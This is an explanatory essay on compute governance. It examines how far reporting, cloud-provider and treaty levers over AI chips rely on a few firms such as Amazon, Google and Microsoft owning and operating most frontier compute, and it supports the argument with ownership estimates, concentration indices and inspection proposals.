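# How Compute Governance Depends on a Few Operators Controlling Frontier Compute

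## Compute, the firms that operate it and the argument from concentration

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Compute, or computing power, is the capacity of chips and their supporting equipment to train and run AI models. Chips are among the few physical things a government can monitor or restrict if it wants to know who is building a powerful model or to prevent someone from building one. They sit in large buildings, use a lot of electricity and have owners, whereas data and software can be sent as files.

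Many of the tools that governments and researchers have proposed place duties on the companies that run data centers or develop AI models in them. There are few such companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called the hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. One argument is that the tools work mainly because the companies are so few. If that is right, a move away from today's chips would matter to governance only to the extent that it changed who runs the machines.

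### Training, running and measuring a frontier model

A large language model is a neural network, essentially a very long list of numbers (the parameters) used to predict what comes next in a text. To train one, the developer starts with arbitrary parameters, then repeatedly runs text through the network, compares its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly better. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to training and inference, namely data, algorithms and compute, each of which requires skilled people.

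Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second measures speed. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and inference takes about two per parameter for each token. Training a hypothetical model on 20 trillion tokens, with all of its 500 billion parameters used on every token, therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 1,000-token answer from that model takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as 60 billion answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has around a billion users (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), and sixty such answers for each of them would use as much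 compute as the training run.

Nvidia's H100, a GPU (graphics processing unit, a type of chip first designed for drawing images), can perform roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at its peak. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list of known runs, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At peak speed, a single H100 would need some 16,000 years to do this, and a hundred thousand would need two months. A real run would take longer, because the chips never all run at full speed without pause. They also have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them in one place and join them with very fast links. Frontier compute consists of large installations of this kind, which develop and run the most capable models of the day.

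A rule that covers only a model's final training run leaves out most of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Since developers now use chips of many designs, comparisons need a common unit, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent. The method in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) is to take a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations, divide it by the H100's, and multiply by the number of chips:

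H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed)

Google's seventh-generation TPU, an AI chip, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The comparison uses 8-bit speeds, or 16-bit speeds for chips that cannot work in 8 bits. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 1.2 million. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the range for Anthropic is 0.8 to 1.7 million.

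H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic. Memory and the links between chips also affect how much useful work a machine does, and for inference their effect can be large. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared growth in the capacity to run AI agents with growth in 8-bit computing capacity, which rose only 2.6-fold over the same period. The unit is good enough for comparing who has the most compute, but it is a rougher guide to what that compute can do.

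### Owner, operator and user

The owner of compute holds title to the chips, the operator runs the machines, and the user supplies the workloads. Google fills all three roles within one corporate group. It owns and operates the chips, and its laboratory Google DeepMind trains models on part of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess of slightly under half for that share. Elsewhere, the roles are divided among different companies.

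Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses. In April 2026, it was training and serving Claude on more than a million Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designed, and it committed over $100 billion across ten years to Amazon's cloud business in return for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. The same month, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for several more gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Under both arrangements, the cloud company owns and operates the hardware that Anthropic uses.

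Anthropic's prospectus for a stock market listing, published in October 2026, shows how far it relies on compute that other firms own. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its three main cloud suppliers, plus deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 on Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns. It also describes a new programme, Anthropic Direct, as the company setting up its own data centres, but partners would find the land and power and manage the sites. Anthropic would lease the compute from them for $125.2 billion over five years. The partners may not own the buildings either. The financial group Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, will fund and own new American data centres and rent them to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic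 spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with some $321.4 billion of signed leases that had yet to start, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

Deals like these can split even the operator's role. One company may manage the power, cooling and building while another decides which jobs run on the chips. An inspector would go to the first company for a site's electricity use and to the second for a log of training runs. Compute can also be resold. Microsoft rents some of its compute from neoclouds (newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) and rents it on to its own customers. And when a cloud company sells access to a lab's model as one of its own services, the lab may have no operational control over the machines involved. The estimates in Epoch AI's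 *AI Chip Users Documentation* have to allow for this.

A list of who owns AI chips looks quite different from a list of who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset, assigns rented compute to the cloud company rather than the lab, so the million Trainium2 chips that Anthropic uses appear under Amazon. The list of owners is often more useful for regulation, because whoever runs a machine can keep records on its users and cut them off.

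### The four properties of compute

Governments already subsidise compute for universities and build national supercomputers, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Sastry and colleagues sort the possible aims of such policies into visibility (knowing who is developing what), allocation (changing who gets to develop it) and enforcement (responding when someone breaks a rule). They think four properties make compute better suited to these aims than data, algorithms or talent.

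Thousands of chips in one place are easy to detect because they need cooling, permits and a large power supply. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that drew up to dozens of megawatts. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's whole fleet came to 1.9 gigawatts, based on figures OpenAI disclosed. But finding a data centre does not show whether it is used for AI, because most also do ordinary computing and only someone with access to the machines can tell which is which.

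Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Nobody can do this with a published algorithm, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Compute is quantifiable, meaning that chips are easy to count and their speed is easy to rate. Officials can therefore write numerical rules for compute, which they can hardly do for the talent of a research team.

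The fourth property is supply-chain concentration. Sastry and colleagues focus mainly on companies that make chips or the machines that make chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricated the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC relied on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, because so few firms control it that a government can regulate the whole supply through them. Sastry and colleagues mention cloud computing only briefly in the same list.

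Sastry and colleagues observe that a significant share of frontier compute could come under regulation because it sits in "a relatively small number of data centers". That doesn't establish that there are few operators, since each data centre could have a different one. Sastry and colleagues address operators elsewhere, saying that outside China a few cloud providers, primarily Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control most of the data centres able to train large models.

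Concentration in the chip supply chain and concentration among the firms that operate compute need not go together. A chip that could be made without ASML's machines would weaken the control governments have through ASML, but Amazon might still buy a million of them. Sastry and colleagues warn that the supply chain could change over time.

### The argument in steps

A lever here is any tool an authority can use to see, limit or put conditions on the use of compute. Facility-level levers apply to the data centre, whose operator may have to report a very large cluster of chips. Cloud-level levers apply to the provider that rents out compute, which may have to check customers' identities. Model-level levers apply to the developer, who may have to notify the government of any training run above a set number of FLOP. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President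 Trump revoked in January 2025, contained a lever of each kind.

The argument from concentration then runs:

1. The levers of compute governance act on operators.
2. They work because operators are few.
3. Operators are few for reasons that may not depend on the kind of chip they run.
4. So whether the levers survive a change of hardware depends on market structure, and not on the substrate, the physical kind of hardware that does the computing (GPUs, say, or chips that compute with light).

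Step 1 is roughly right. Export controls are an exception because they act on the sellers of chips. Model-level rules are a partial exception because they apply to developers, and a developer like Anthropic uses compute but does not operate it. The operator still matters there because it can check what a developer reports. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes this role for "compute providers". It counts companies such as Meta that supply compute mostly to themselves, so that a lab cannot escape the rules by running its own machines.

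Heim and colleagues give a reason for step 3 in passing when they say that AI developers rent compute because infrastructure costs so much to build and large installations are cheaper to run per unit. Neither fact is obviously specific to GPUs. Anthropic's practice adds mild support, since it uses Trainium chips, TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and still rents most of its compute from a few very large companies. All of those chips are digital silicon, so the example shows that a new chip design can leave the same operators in place, but it is little evidence about a wholly different technology.

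The conclusion is also too strong if it means that the substrate makes no difference. Two of the other three properties depend on hardware. A machine that did the same work on a hundredth of the power would be harder to find, and one that did not compute in discrete operations would be harder to rate in FLOP, whoever ran it. A defender of the argument can reply that a regulator facing five known operators needs satellite images less because it can ask the operators directly. That reply is reasonable for companies that obey the law, and it again depends on there being few operators.

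Most of the disagreement is likely to be over step 2, since its "because" can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, concentration is necessary, and the levers fail once there are many operators. On the weak reading, concentration makes enforcement easier. The same levers still work with more operators, but they take more inspectors and paperwork, and more violations get through.

The precedents that Heim and colleagues cite for their proposal favour the weak reading. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to keep records, verify identities and refuse suspicious customers, and the United States alone has several thousand banks, so a large number of operators does not make such duties impossible. The rules do not stop all money laundering, and how much similar gaps would matter for compute depends on the purpose of the lever. Statistics on national compute use remain informative if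 a few small operators fail to report, but a ban on a dangerous kind of training run fails as soon as one capable operator is willing to host it. For a ban, then, the strong reading may be close to the truth. If the strong reading holds, hardware that spread frontier compute across hundreds of operators would make the lever unworkable, whereas on the weak reading a government could keep it by paying for more enforcement.

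## How concentrated frontier compute is

No public dataset lists the companies that operate the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's list of chip owners is the nearest substitute, and it works fairly well because the large cloud companies mostly run the chips they own. By that list, the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, the latest period for which Epoch AI had final figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total.

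### How the ownership estimates work

Few companies disclose how many AI chips they have bought, so Epoch AI estimates how many each chip company sold from its revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. Google and Amazon kept essentially all of their own TPUs and Trainium chips through 2025, so those are easy to assign. Nvidia's chips, about two-thirds of the total, are harder to assign. Nvidia told investors that its four or five largest customers accounted for roughly half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much came from each.

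Epoch AI then compares the result with what the companies spent. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Keeping that share for 2025 would have implied that Nvidia was getting a smaller part of Meta's fast-growing capital spending, which seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It also corrects for the lower prices hyperscalers pay. These are perhaps 5–10% below what neoclouds pay, so a dollar buys hyperscalers 3–6% more chips than it would at the average price.

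The estimate for CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is firmer because the company reports its power capacity every quarter. It had 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that this would run about 780,000 H100-equivalents, based on the power each kind of chip needs. It then adds chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed, for a total of about 850,000. At typical rental prices, the fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

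Most of the other figures have wide margins. Google's TPUs, for example, could amount to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The dataset omits chips designed by Meta and Microsoft, which Epoch AI thinks are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's, so the hyperscalers' true share may be slightly higher. An Epoch AI newsletter on the same dataset put the five companies' share at about two-thirds of world compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The share is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, but both the dataset and the newsletter show it rising.

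The count also includes chips that are not yet running, because chips are counted when the seller books the revenue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

### The concentration ratio and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

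Economists have two common measures of concentration. The concentration ratio CR5 is the combined share of the five largest firms, here 71%. It would be the same if one firm had 67% and the other four had 1% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) picks up that difference by squaring each firm's share, in percentage points, before adding:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. A rough calculation is possible using Epoch AI's rounded totals for the hyperscalers, as reposted on longform.social, and its estimates for CoreWeave and for xAI, the AI developer now part of SpaceX.

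| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| All others | 4.35 | 21.8% | 0 to 92 |

The last row is a range because nobody has a full breakdown of the remaining owners. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so no other firm should have more than about 4.3%. If firms of that size held the whole remainder, they would add 92 points to the HHI. If hundreds of small firms held it instead, they would add almost nothing. This puts the HHI between about 1,265 and 1,360, roughly the same as in a market of seven or eight equal firms.

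Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index exceeds 1,800, and the ownership of AI compute is well below that threshold. But the threshold is meant to identify markets where firms could raise prices. An AI regulator cares more about how many firms it must deal with to reach most of the compute, and by that measure concentration is strikingly high. Five firms own 71% of the compute, and seven own 78%. The rest is spread across many more owners, including at least dozens of neoclouds that, according to Epoch AI, may own most of the remaining Nvidia chips.

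### Operators and users

On the available evidence, counting operators instead of owners makes little difference to measured concentration. The main difficulty in counting operators is compute that one cloud company rents from another. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that 45% of the company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 came from Microsoft and 20% from OpenAI. Assigning 45% of CoreWeave's chips to Microsoft, on the assumption that Microsoft decides who uses them, would raise Microsoft's share of world compute by about two percentage points and the HHI by about 60 points.

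A single site can be harder to assign to one company. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, exists to supply compute to OpenAI, but OpenAI has no stake in it. The developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips. Epoch AI puts the campus at about 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, and a list of compute by chip owner would credit it all to Oracle.

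Users give a very different picture. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five frontier labs used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference:

| Lab | Median, million H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of 16 million in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
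| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together they come to 6.1 million, or about 38% of the compute in operation. Epoch AI's May article had also found that the five labs probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute. Smaller developers, services that run openly published models, and systems for images, biology and advertising probably account for much of the rest. If chips took two quarters to install, 6.1 million would be 51% of a world total of 12 million, but a longer delay would also lower the estimates for the labs inside Google and Meta.

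The ranges are widest for those two labs because neither parent company says how it divides its machines. For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 3.4 million H100-equivalents that Google probably had running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates, with what it calls "significant guesswork", that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half, through products sold to companies, and 57% of the rest. DeepMind's share is then 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Advertising and recommendation systems use the same chips, and at Meta they may take half.

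Estimates of compute use also depend on whether the user is defined as the lab or the whole company. The half of its compute that Google uses internally, plus DeepMind's part of the cloud half, comes to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, which would make Google a larger user than OpenAI. A rule for developers of frontier models would apply to the lab, whereas a duty to report all large workloads would also cover Google's advertising systems.

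Concentration rises again if one counts only the frontier labs' own compute. The HHI among the five labs is about 2,200, above the American threshold. This somewhat overstates concentration across the whole frontier because it leaves out Chinese developers and the in-house labs at Amazon and Microsoft.

More firms could host a frontier training run than currently train frontier models. A hundred thousand H100s could do the largest known run in two months, and each of the seven named owners in the first table has at least five times that many. Tesla reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for AI training in September 2025, according to Epoch AI. These figures are totals across all of a company's sites, so they show only which firms might have enough for a run. But some single sites are large enough. Amazon's campus in Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the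 end of 2025.

Compute use is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world total tripled. If the two companies' combined share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and neither company could sustain that growth for long unless chip production expanded much faster.

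### Signs of spreading in 2026

Nvidia's sales suggest that ownership, at least, is becoming less concentrated. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, customers other than hyperscalers supplied $47.5 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, or 44%, according to the filing summary in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Their share had been 31% a year earlier. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August that these customers would make up "roughly half" of the data-centre business (Fortune, 2026). Their share then slipped from 45.3% to 44.1%. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, links the dip to Nvidia's stricter terms for financing neoclouds.

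The change looks less like a trend over a longer period. In Nvidia's quarterly figures, the non-hyperscale share fell from 52% in early 2024 to 31% in the autumn of 2025, then recovered to 45% by July 2026. Hyperscalers were therefore taking a growing share of Nvidia's output for most of the period in which Epoch AI found their ownership rising, and almost all of the other customers' recovery came after Epoch AI's series ended.

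The exact percentages depend on how Nvidia sorts its customers, which it changed in mid-2026. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, the hyperscale share was 54% in the earlier version of Nvidia's table and 68% in the later one. Both versions show the share falling in the following quarter, by four points in the earlier version and ten in the later one. The category also doesn't match Epoch AI's five companies, because it covers public clouds and "the world's largest consumer Internet companies", according to Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

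Chips from other makers, which Nvidia's revenue doesn't include, explain much of the remaining gap between the two sets of figures. The five hyperscalers own about 60% of all Nvidia compute but 71% of all AI compute, mainly because of Google's TPUs, which amount to about 3.7 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia keeps supplying about two-thirds of new compute and the hyperscalers keep their present share of the rest, their share of all new compute will depend on how much of Nvidia's output they take. Taking 56%, as the latest revenue split suggests, would give them about 68% of new compute. Taking 50%, as the earlier version of the table had it for the quarter to April 2026, would give them about 64%. Either figure would slowly lower their 71% share of all AI compute. Faster growth in Google's and Amazon's own chips would raise it again, and some analysts expect more than 4 million TPUs in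 2026, about twice as many as in 2025.

Nvidia's other customers are not all small or independent. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen American and European neoclouds combined, and its two biggest customers are Microsoft and OpenAI. When a neocloud buys chips and rents them to a hyperscaler, more companies own chips, but the same few companies still decide how most of the chips are used. This might help an inspector, because two firms would have records of the same workload.

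The labs' own projects would add a few large owners. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI reads Broadcom's statements as a plan to deliver 1 gigawatt of them during 2026. That is about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than either Anthropic's total use or Oracle's holdings at the end of 2025. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) quotes a passage of Anthropic's prospectus in which the company says it hopes its leased data centres will make it less dependent on cloud companies, and that it buys some of the equipment for them directly. Klein already classes Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX as hyperscalers. On that count there would be eight large operators instead of five, which is still a small number for a regulator to oversee.

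SpaceX's rental deals show that compute can become less concentrated among cloud suppliers while becoming more concentrated among the labs that use it. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. It also rents capacity to Google. The cloud market gains a supplier, and Anthropic becomes less dependent on Amazon and Google. But the compute passes from the smallest of the five labs to one of the larger ones. Moving Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the end-of-2025 figures raises the HHI among the five labs from about 2,200 to about 2,360.

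### Jurisdiction

All seven owners named in the first table are American, so companies under one government's jurisdiction held at least 78% of the world's AI compute. Some of their chips may be outside the United States. Epoch AI does not track where the chips are, but it notes that American hyperscalers often build data centers abroad.

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, is a census of the regions where the largest cloud companies offer GPUs to the public. It sorts countries into a "Compute North", which hosts chips suited to training, a "Compute South", whose chips are more useful for running finished models, and "Compute Deserts", which have no public cloud GPUs. The census shows where each kind of chip is offered but not how many there are, and it leaves out data centres that companies such as Meta keep for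 themselves. A country in the Compute North can send inspectors into a data centre on its soil even when a foreign company runs it, but a Compute Desert has no such data centre to inspect and would have to rely on another government or on the provider's cooperation.

Some governments are trying to build up their countries' own AI capacity. Projects to do this outside the United States, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. The main customers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI points out that companies, often local neoclouds, usually own the hardware even when a national government champions the project.

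Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about a fifth of Google's share, and Epoch AI finds that their share has been falling. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of that compute, measured by the chips' rated speed. The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips that Chinese customers had bought legally since 2022. Including the smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to between 6% and 13%.

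How concentrated compute is within China is much less clear, because Epoch AI groups all "Chinese customers" together instead of listing them by company. Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace to an operator, because most seem to pass through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies. Chinese developers also rent compute abroad, which American export rules still allowed in early 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, depends for part of its compute on the American company Oracle, whose data centres for Chinese clients are reportedly outside China.

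## How facility, cloud and model levers depend on the number of operators

A lever may depend on there being few sites, operators, customers or developers, and these numbers can change independently. One company may run forty data centres, for example, and a single site may serve as many developers. Assessing each lever means identifying which of its steps would fail if one of these numbers grew.

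### Facility level: registering, finding and inspecting clusters

The simplest facility-level lever is a register, in which operators of large clusters tell the government where each cluster is and how much compute it holds. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second (roughly 100,000 H100s) and internal links faster than 100 gigabits per second. By the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana had more than four times that much compute. Heim and colleagues thought the threshold was too high to catch every cluster that could train a frontier model, but useful for showing the government which companies it needed to deal with.

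A register can work even with many operators. The European Union already makes data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy use, data traffic and waste heat. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 500 kilowatts would power about 700 of them, or fewer counting the rest of each server. An agency can receive thousands of these reports. Finding out whether someone has left a cluster off the register is harder, and the difficulty depends on how many places there are to look.

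The most demanding proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. To prevent secret training, every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of its clusters, listing their locations, the type and number of chips, serial numbers where available, and the links between the chips. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

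The limit of 16 follows from the limits on training. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore pass the lower threshold, but reaching the higher one would be impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

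Lowering the threshold greatly increases the number of places where a cluster could be. The table divides the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 into clusters of equal size. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard such clusters would be to find.

| Cluster size, H100-equivalents | Largest possible number of clusters | Power for the chips alone, at 700 watts each | Difficulty of finding them |
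|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 | 70 megawatts | Easy |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 7 megawatts | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 700 kilowatts | Unclear |
| 100 | 200,000 | 70 kilowatts | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 1.25 million | 11 kilowatts | Challenging |

The real number of clusters is far lower than these ceilings, because much of the world's compute is in very large campuses. But even if only 1% of the world's compute were in clusters of 50 H100-equivalents, there would be 4,000 such clusters.

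Satellites and electricity records work well for finding large data centres. A site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has a big footprint, its own substation and a visible heat signature. An operator could bury the power lines, but the digging would take a long time and satellites would see it. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, since a smelter's power supply could hide a data centre. These methods don't help much with a cluster that draws 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car.

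Power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of twenty technical mechanisms for monitoring and controlling compute. No published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm, and each doubtful site adds to the inspectors' work.

For small clusters, Scher and colleagues rely more on chip makers' and distributors' sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and police work against smugglers. The sales records are valuable mainly because few companies make AI chips. So as the threshold falls, the register depends less on having few operators and more on having few sellers.

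The treaty would also reduce the number of sites. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into larger monitored facilities, but they could still own the chips and use them remotely. If a country still had too many sites for inspectors to cover, the treaty's technical body could order it to consolidate further. Many small operators would become customers of larger ones. A government could therefore use this lever even if compute started out widely spread, provided it could find the small clusters and had the power to move them.

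Inspectors would be at the declared sites continuously, at least at first. They could install cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare what its chips were running, and inspectors could rerun some of the jobs to check these declarations. This takes staff at every site, so inspecting one owner with fifty sites would take about as many inspectors as inspecting fifty owners with one site each.

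The treaty's definition of a cluster covers any chips that could train or run AI, not just GPUs, including hardware designed for other purposes. But its measure of speed also depends on the number of bits in each input, which may have no clear meaning for a machine that computes with continuous quantities. The limit of 16 H100s may not last. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the equivalent limit would be about 5 H100s after one year and fewer than 2 after two years, which is one reason they would also restrict research on AI algorithms.

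### Cloud level: what a provider can see and do

A cloud provider deals with its customers every day and controls the machines they use. Heim and colleagues think it can help a regulator by securing models and data against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing, and enforcing rules by refusing service.

Security benefits most directly from concentration because better locks and firewalls at one provider protect every lab that uses it. Heim and colleagues think current measures are adequate against opportunistic attackers if customers also take good precautions, but not against well-resourced groups such as those backed by states.

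Record keeping needs little new effort because providers already know which machines each customer rented and for how long. They can use this to estimate the largest amount of training the customer could have done:

compute budget = number of chips × peak speed × time × average utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach. Heim and colleagues assume 34%, at which a developer would need about 38,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. They give about 60,000 for this run, which looks too high for the chip's rated speed. Customers can hardly falsify billing records of chip numbers and hours. But the records show only that a customer could have done a training run of that size, since the same chips might have trained ten smaller models or answered chatbot requests.

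Usage data help narrow down what kind of job is running. In 2024 a frontier training run would have kept tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI jobs from signs like these, and on one dataset it reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues warn that researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on only a few kinds of hardware, so jobs in real data centres would be harder to recognise.

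Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, ten of which are training frontier models. The software would catch nine or ten of them but also wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990. The provider could ask the roughly 60 flagged customers for an explanation. With 100,000 customers to check, it would have about 5,000 false alarms, so the method works best when few customers rent enough compute to need checking. Customers may also disguise their jobs, though Heim and colleagues expect this to waste expensive computing time.

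Billing and usage data do not show which model a customer trained, what data went into it or whether the customer tested it for dangerous abilities. Providers normally do not look at customers' code and data. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area where a customer could run a job and prove selected facts about it without revealing the rest, but developers have yet to show that this works for auditing at full scale. Enforcement is also limited, because a provider can easily close an account but cannot shut down only a prohibited model unless it can see the customer's code.

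Having few providers matters most when a customer splits its work among several of them. If the reporting threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer planning a 10²⁷ FLOP run needs more than ten providers to keep each one's share below the threshold. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought it would be very hard to find that many providers with enough capacity, and harder still to use them without anyone noticing.

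This protection has probably weakened since then. Each of ten providers would have to supply about 38,000 H100s for 90 days. At the end of 2025, any of the seven largest owners had enough chips to do this. The smaller owners together had enough for more than a hundred such shares, but nobody knows how many of them could supply one. A run as large as Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need only six providers. Whether such a run would be fast enough to be worthwhile depends on methods for training across many sites.

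Cloud providers could detect a training run split among them by comparing records. They would have to track how fast each customer used compute as well as the total, since a developer could train part of a model with one provider and then move to the next. Sharing customer data among competitors raises antitrust problems, and an arrangement that ten providers could manage would be much harder for a thousand. A developer refused by one provider can also go to another, possibly in a country with weaker rules.

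### Customer identification after Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers report any foreign customer that used their services to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry this out. The rule would have required providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its ultimate owners. A government advisory committee on telecommunications had already criticised such broad checks as ineffective against cyber threats and harmful to privacy and American providers' competitiveness. Heim and colleagues would check only customers that rent frontier-scale compute. There are few of these, so a provider could investigate each one as thoroughly as a bank investigates a high-risk client.

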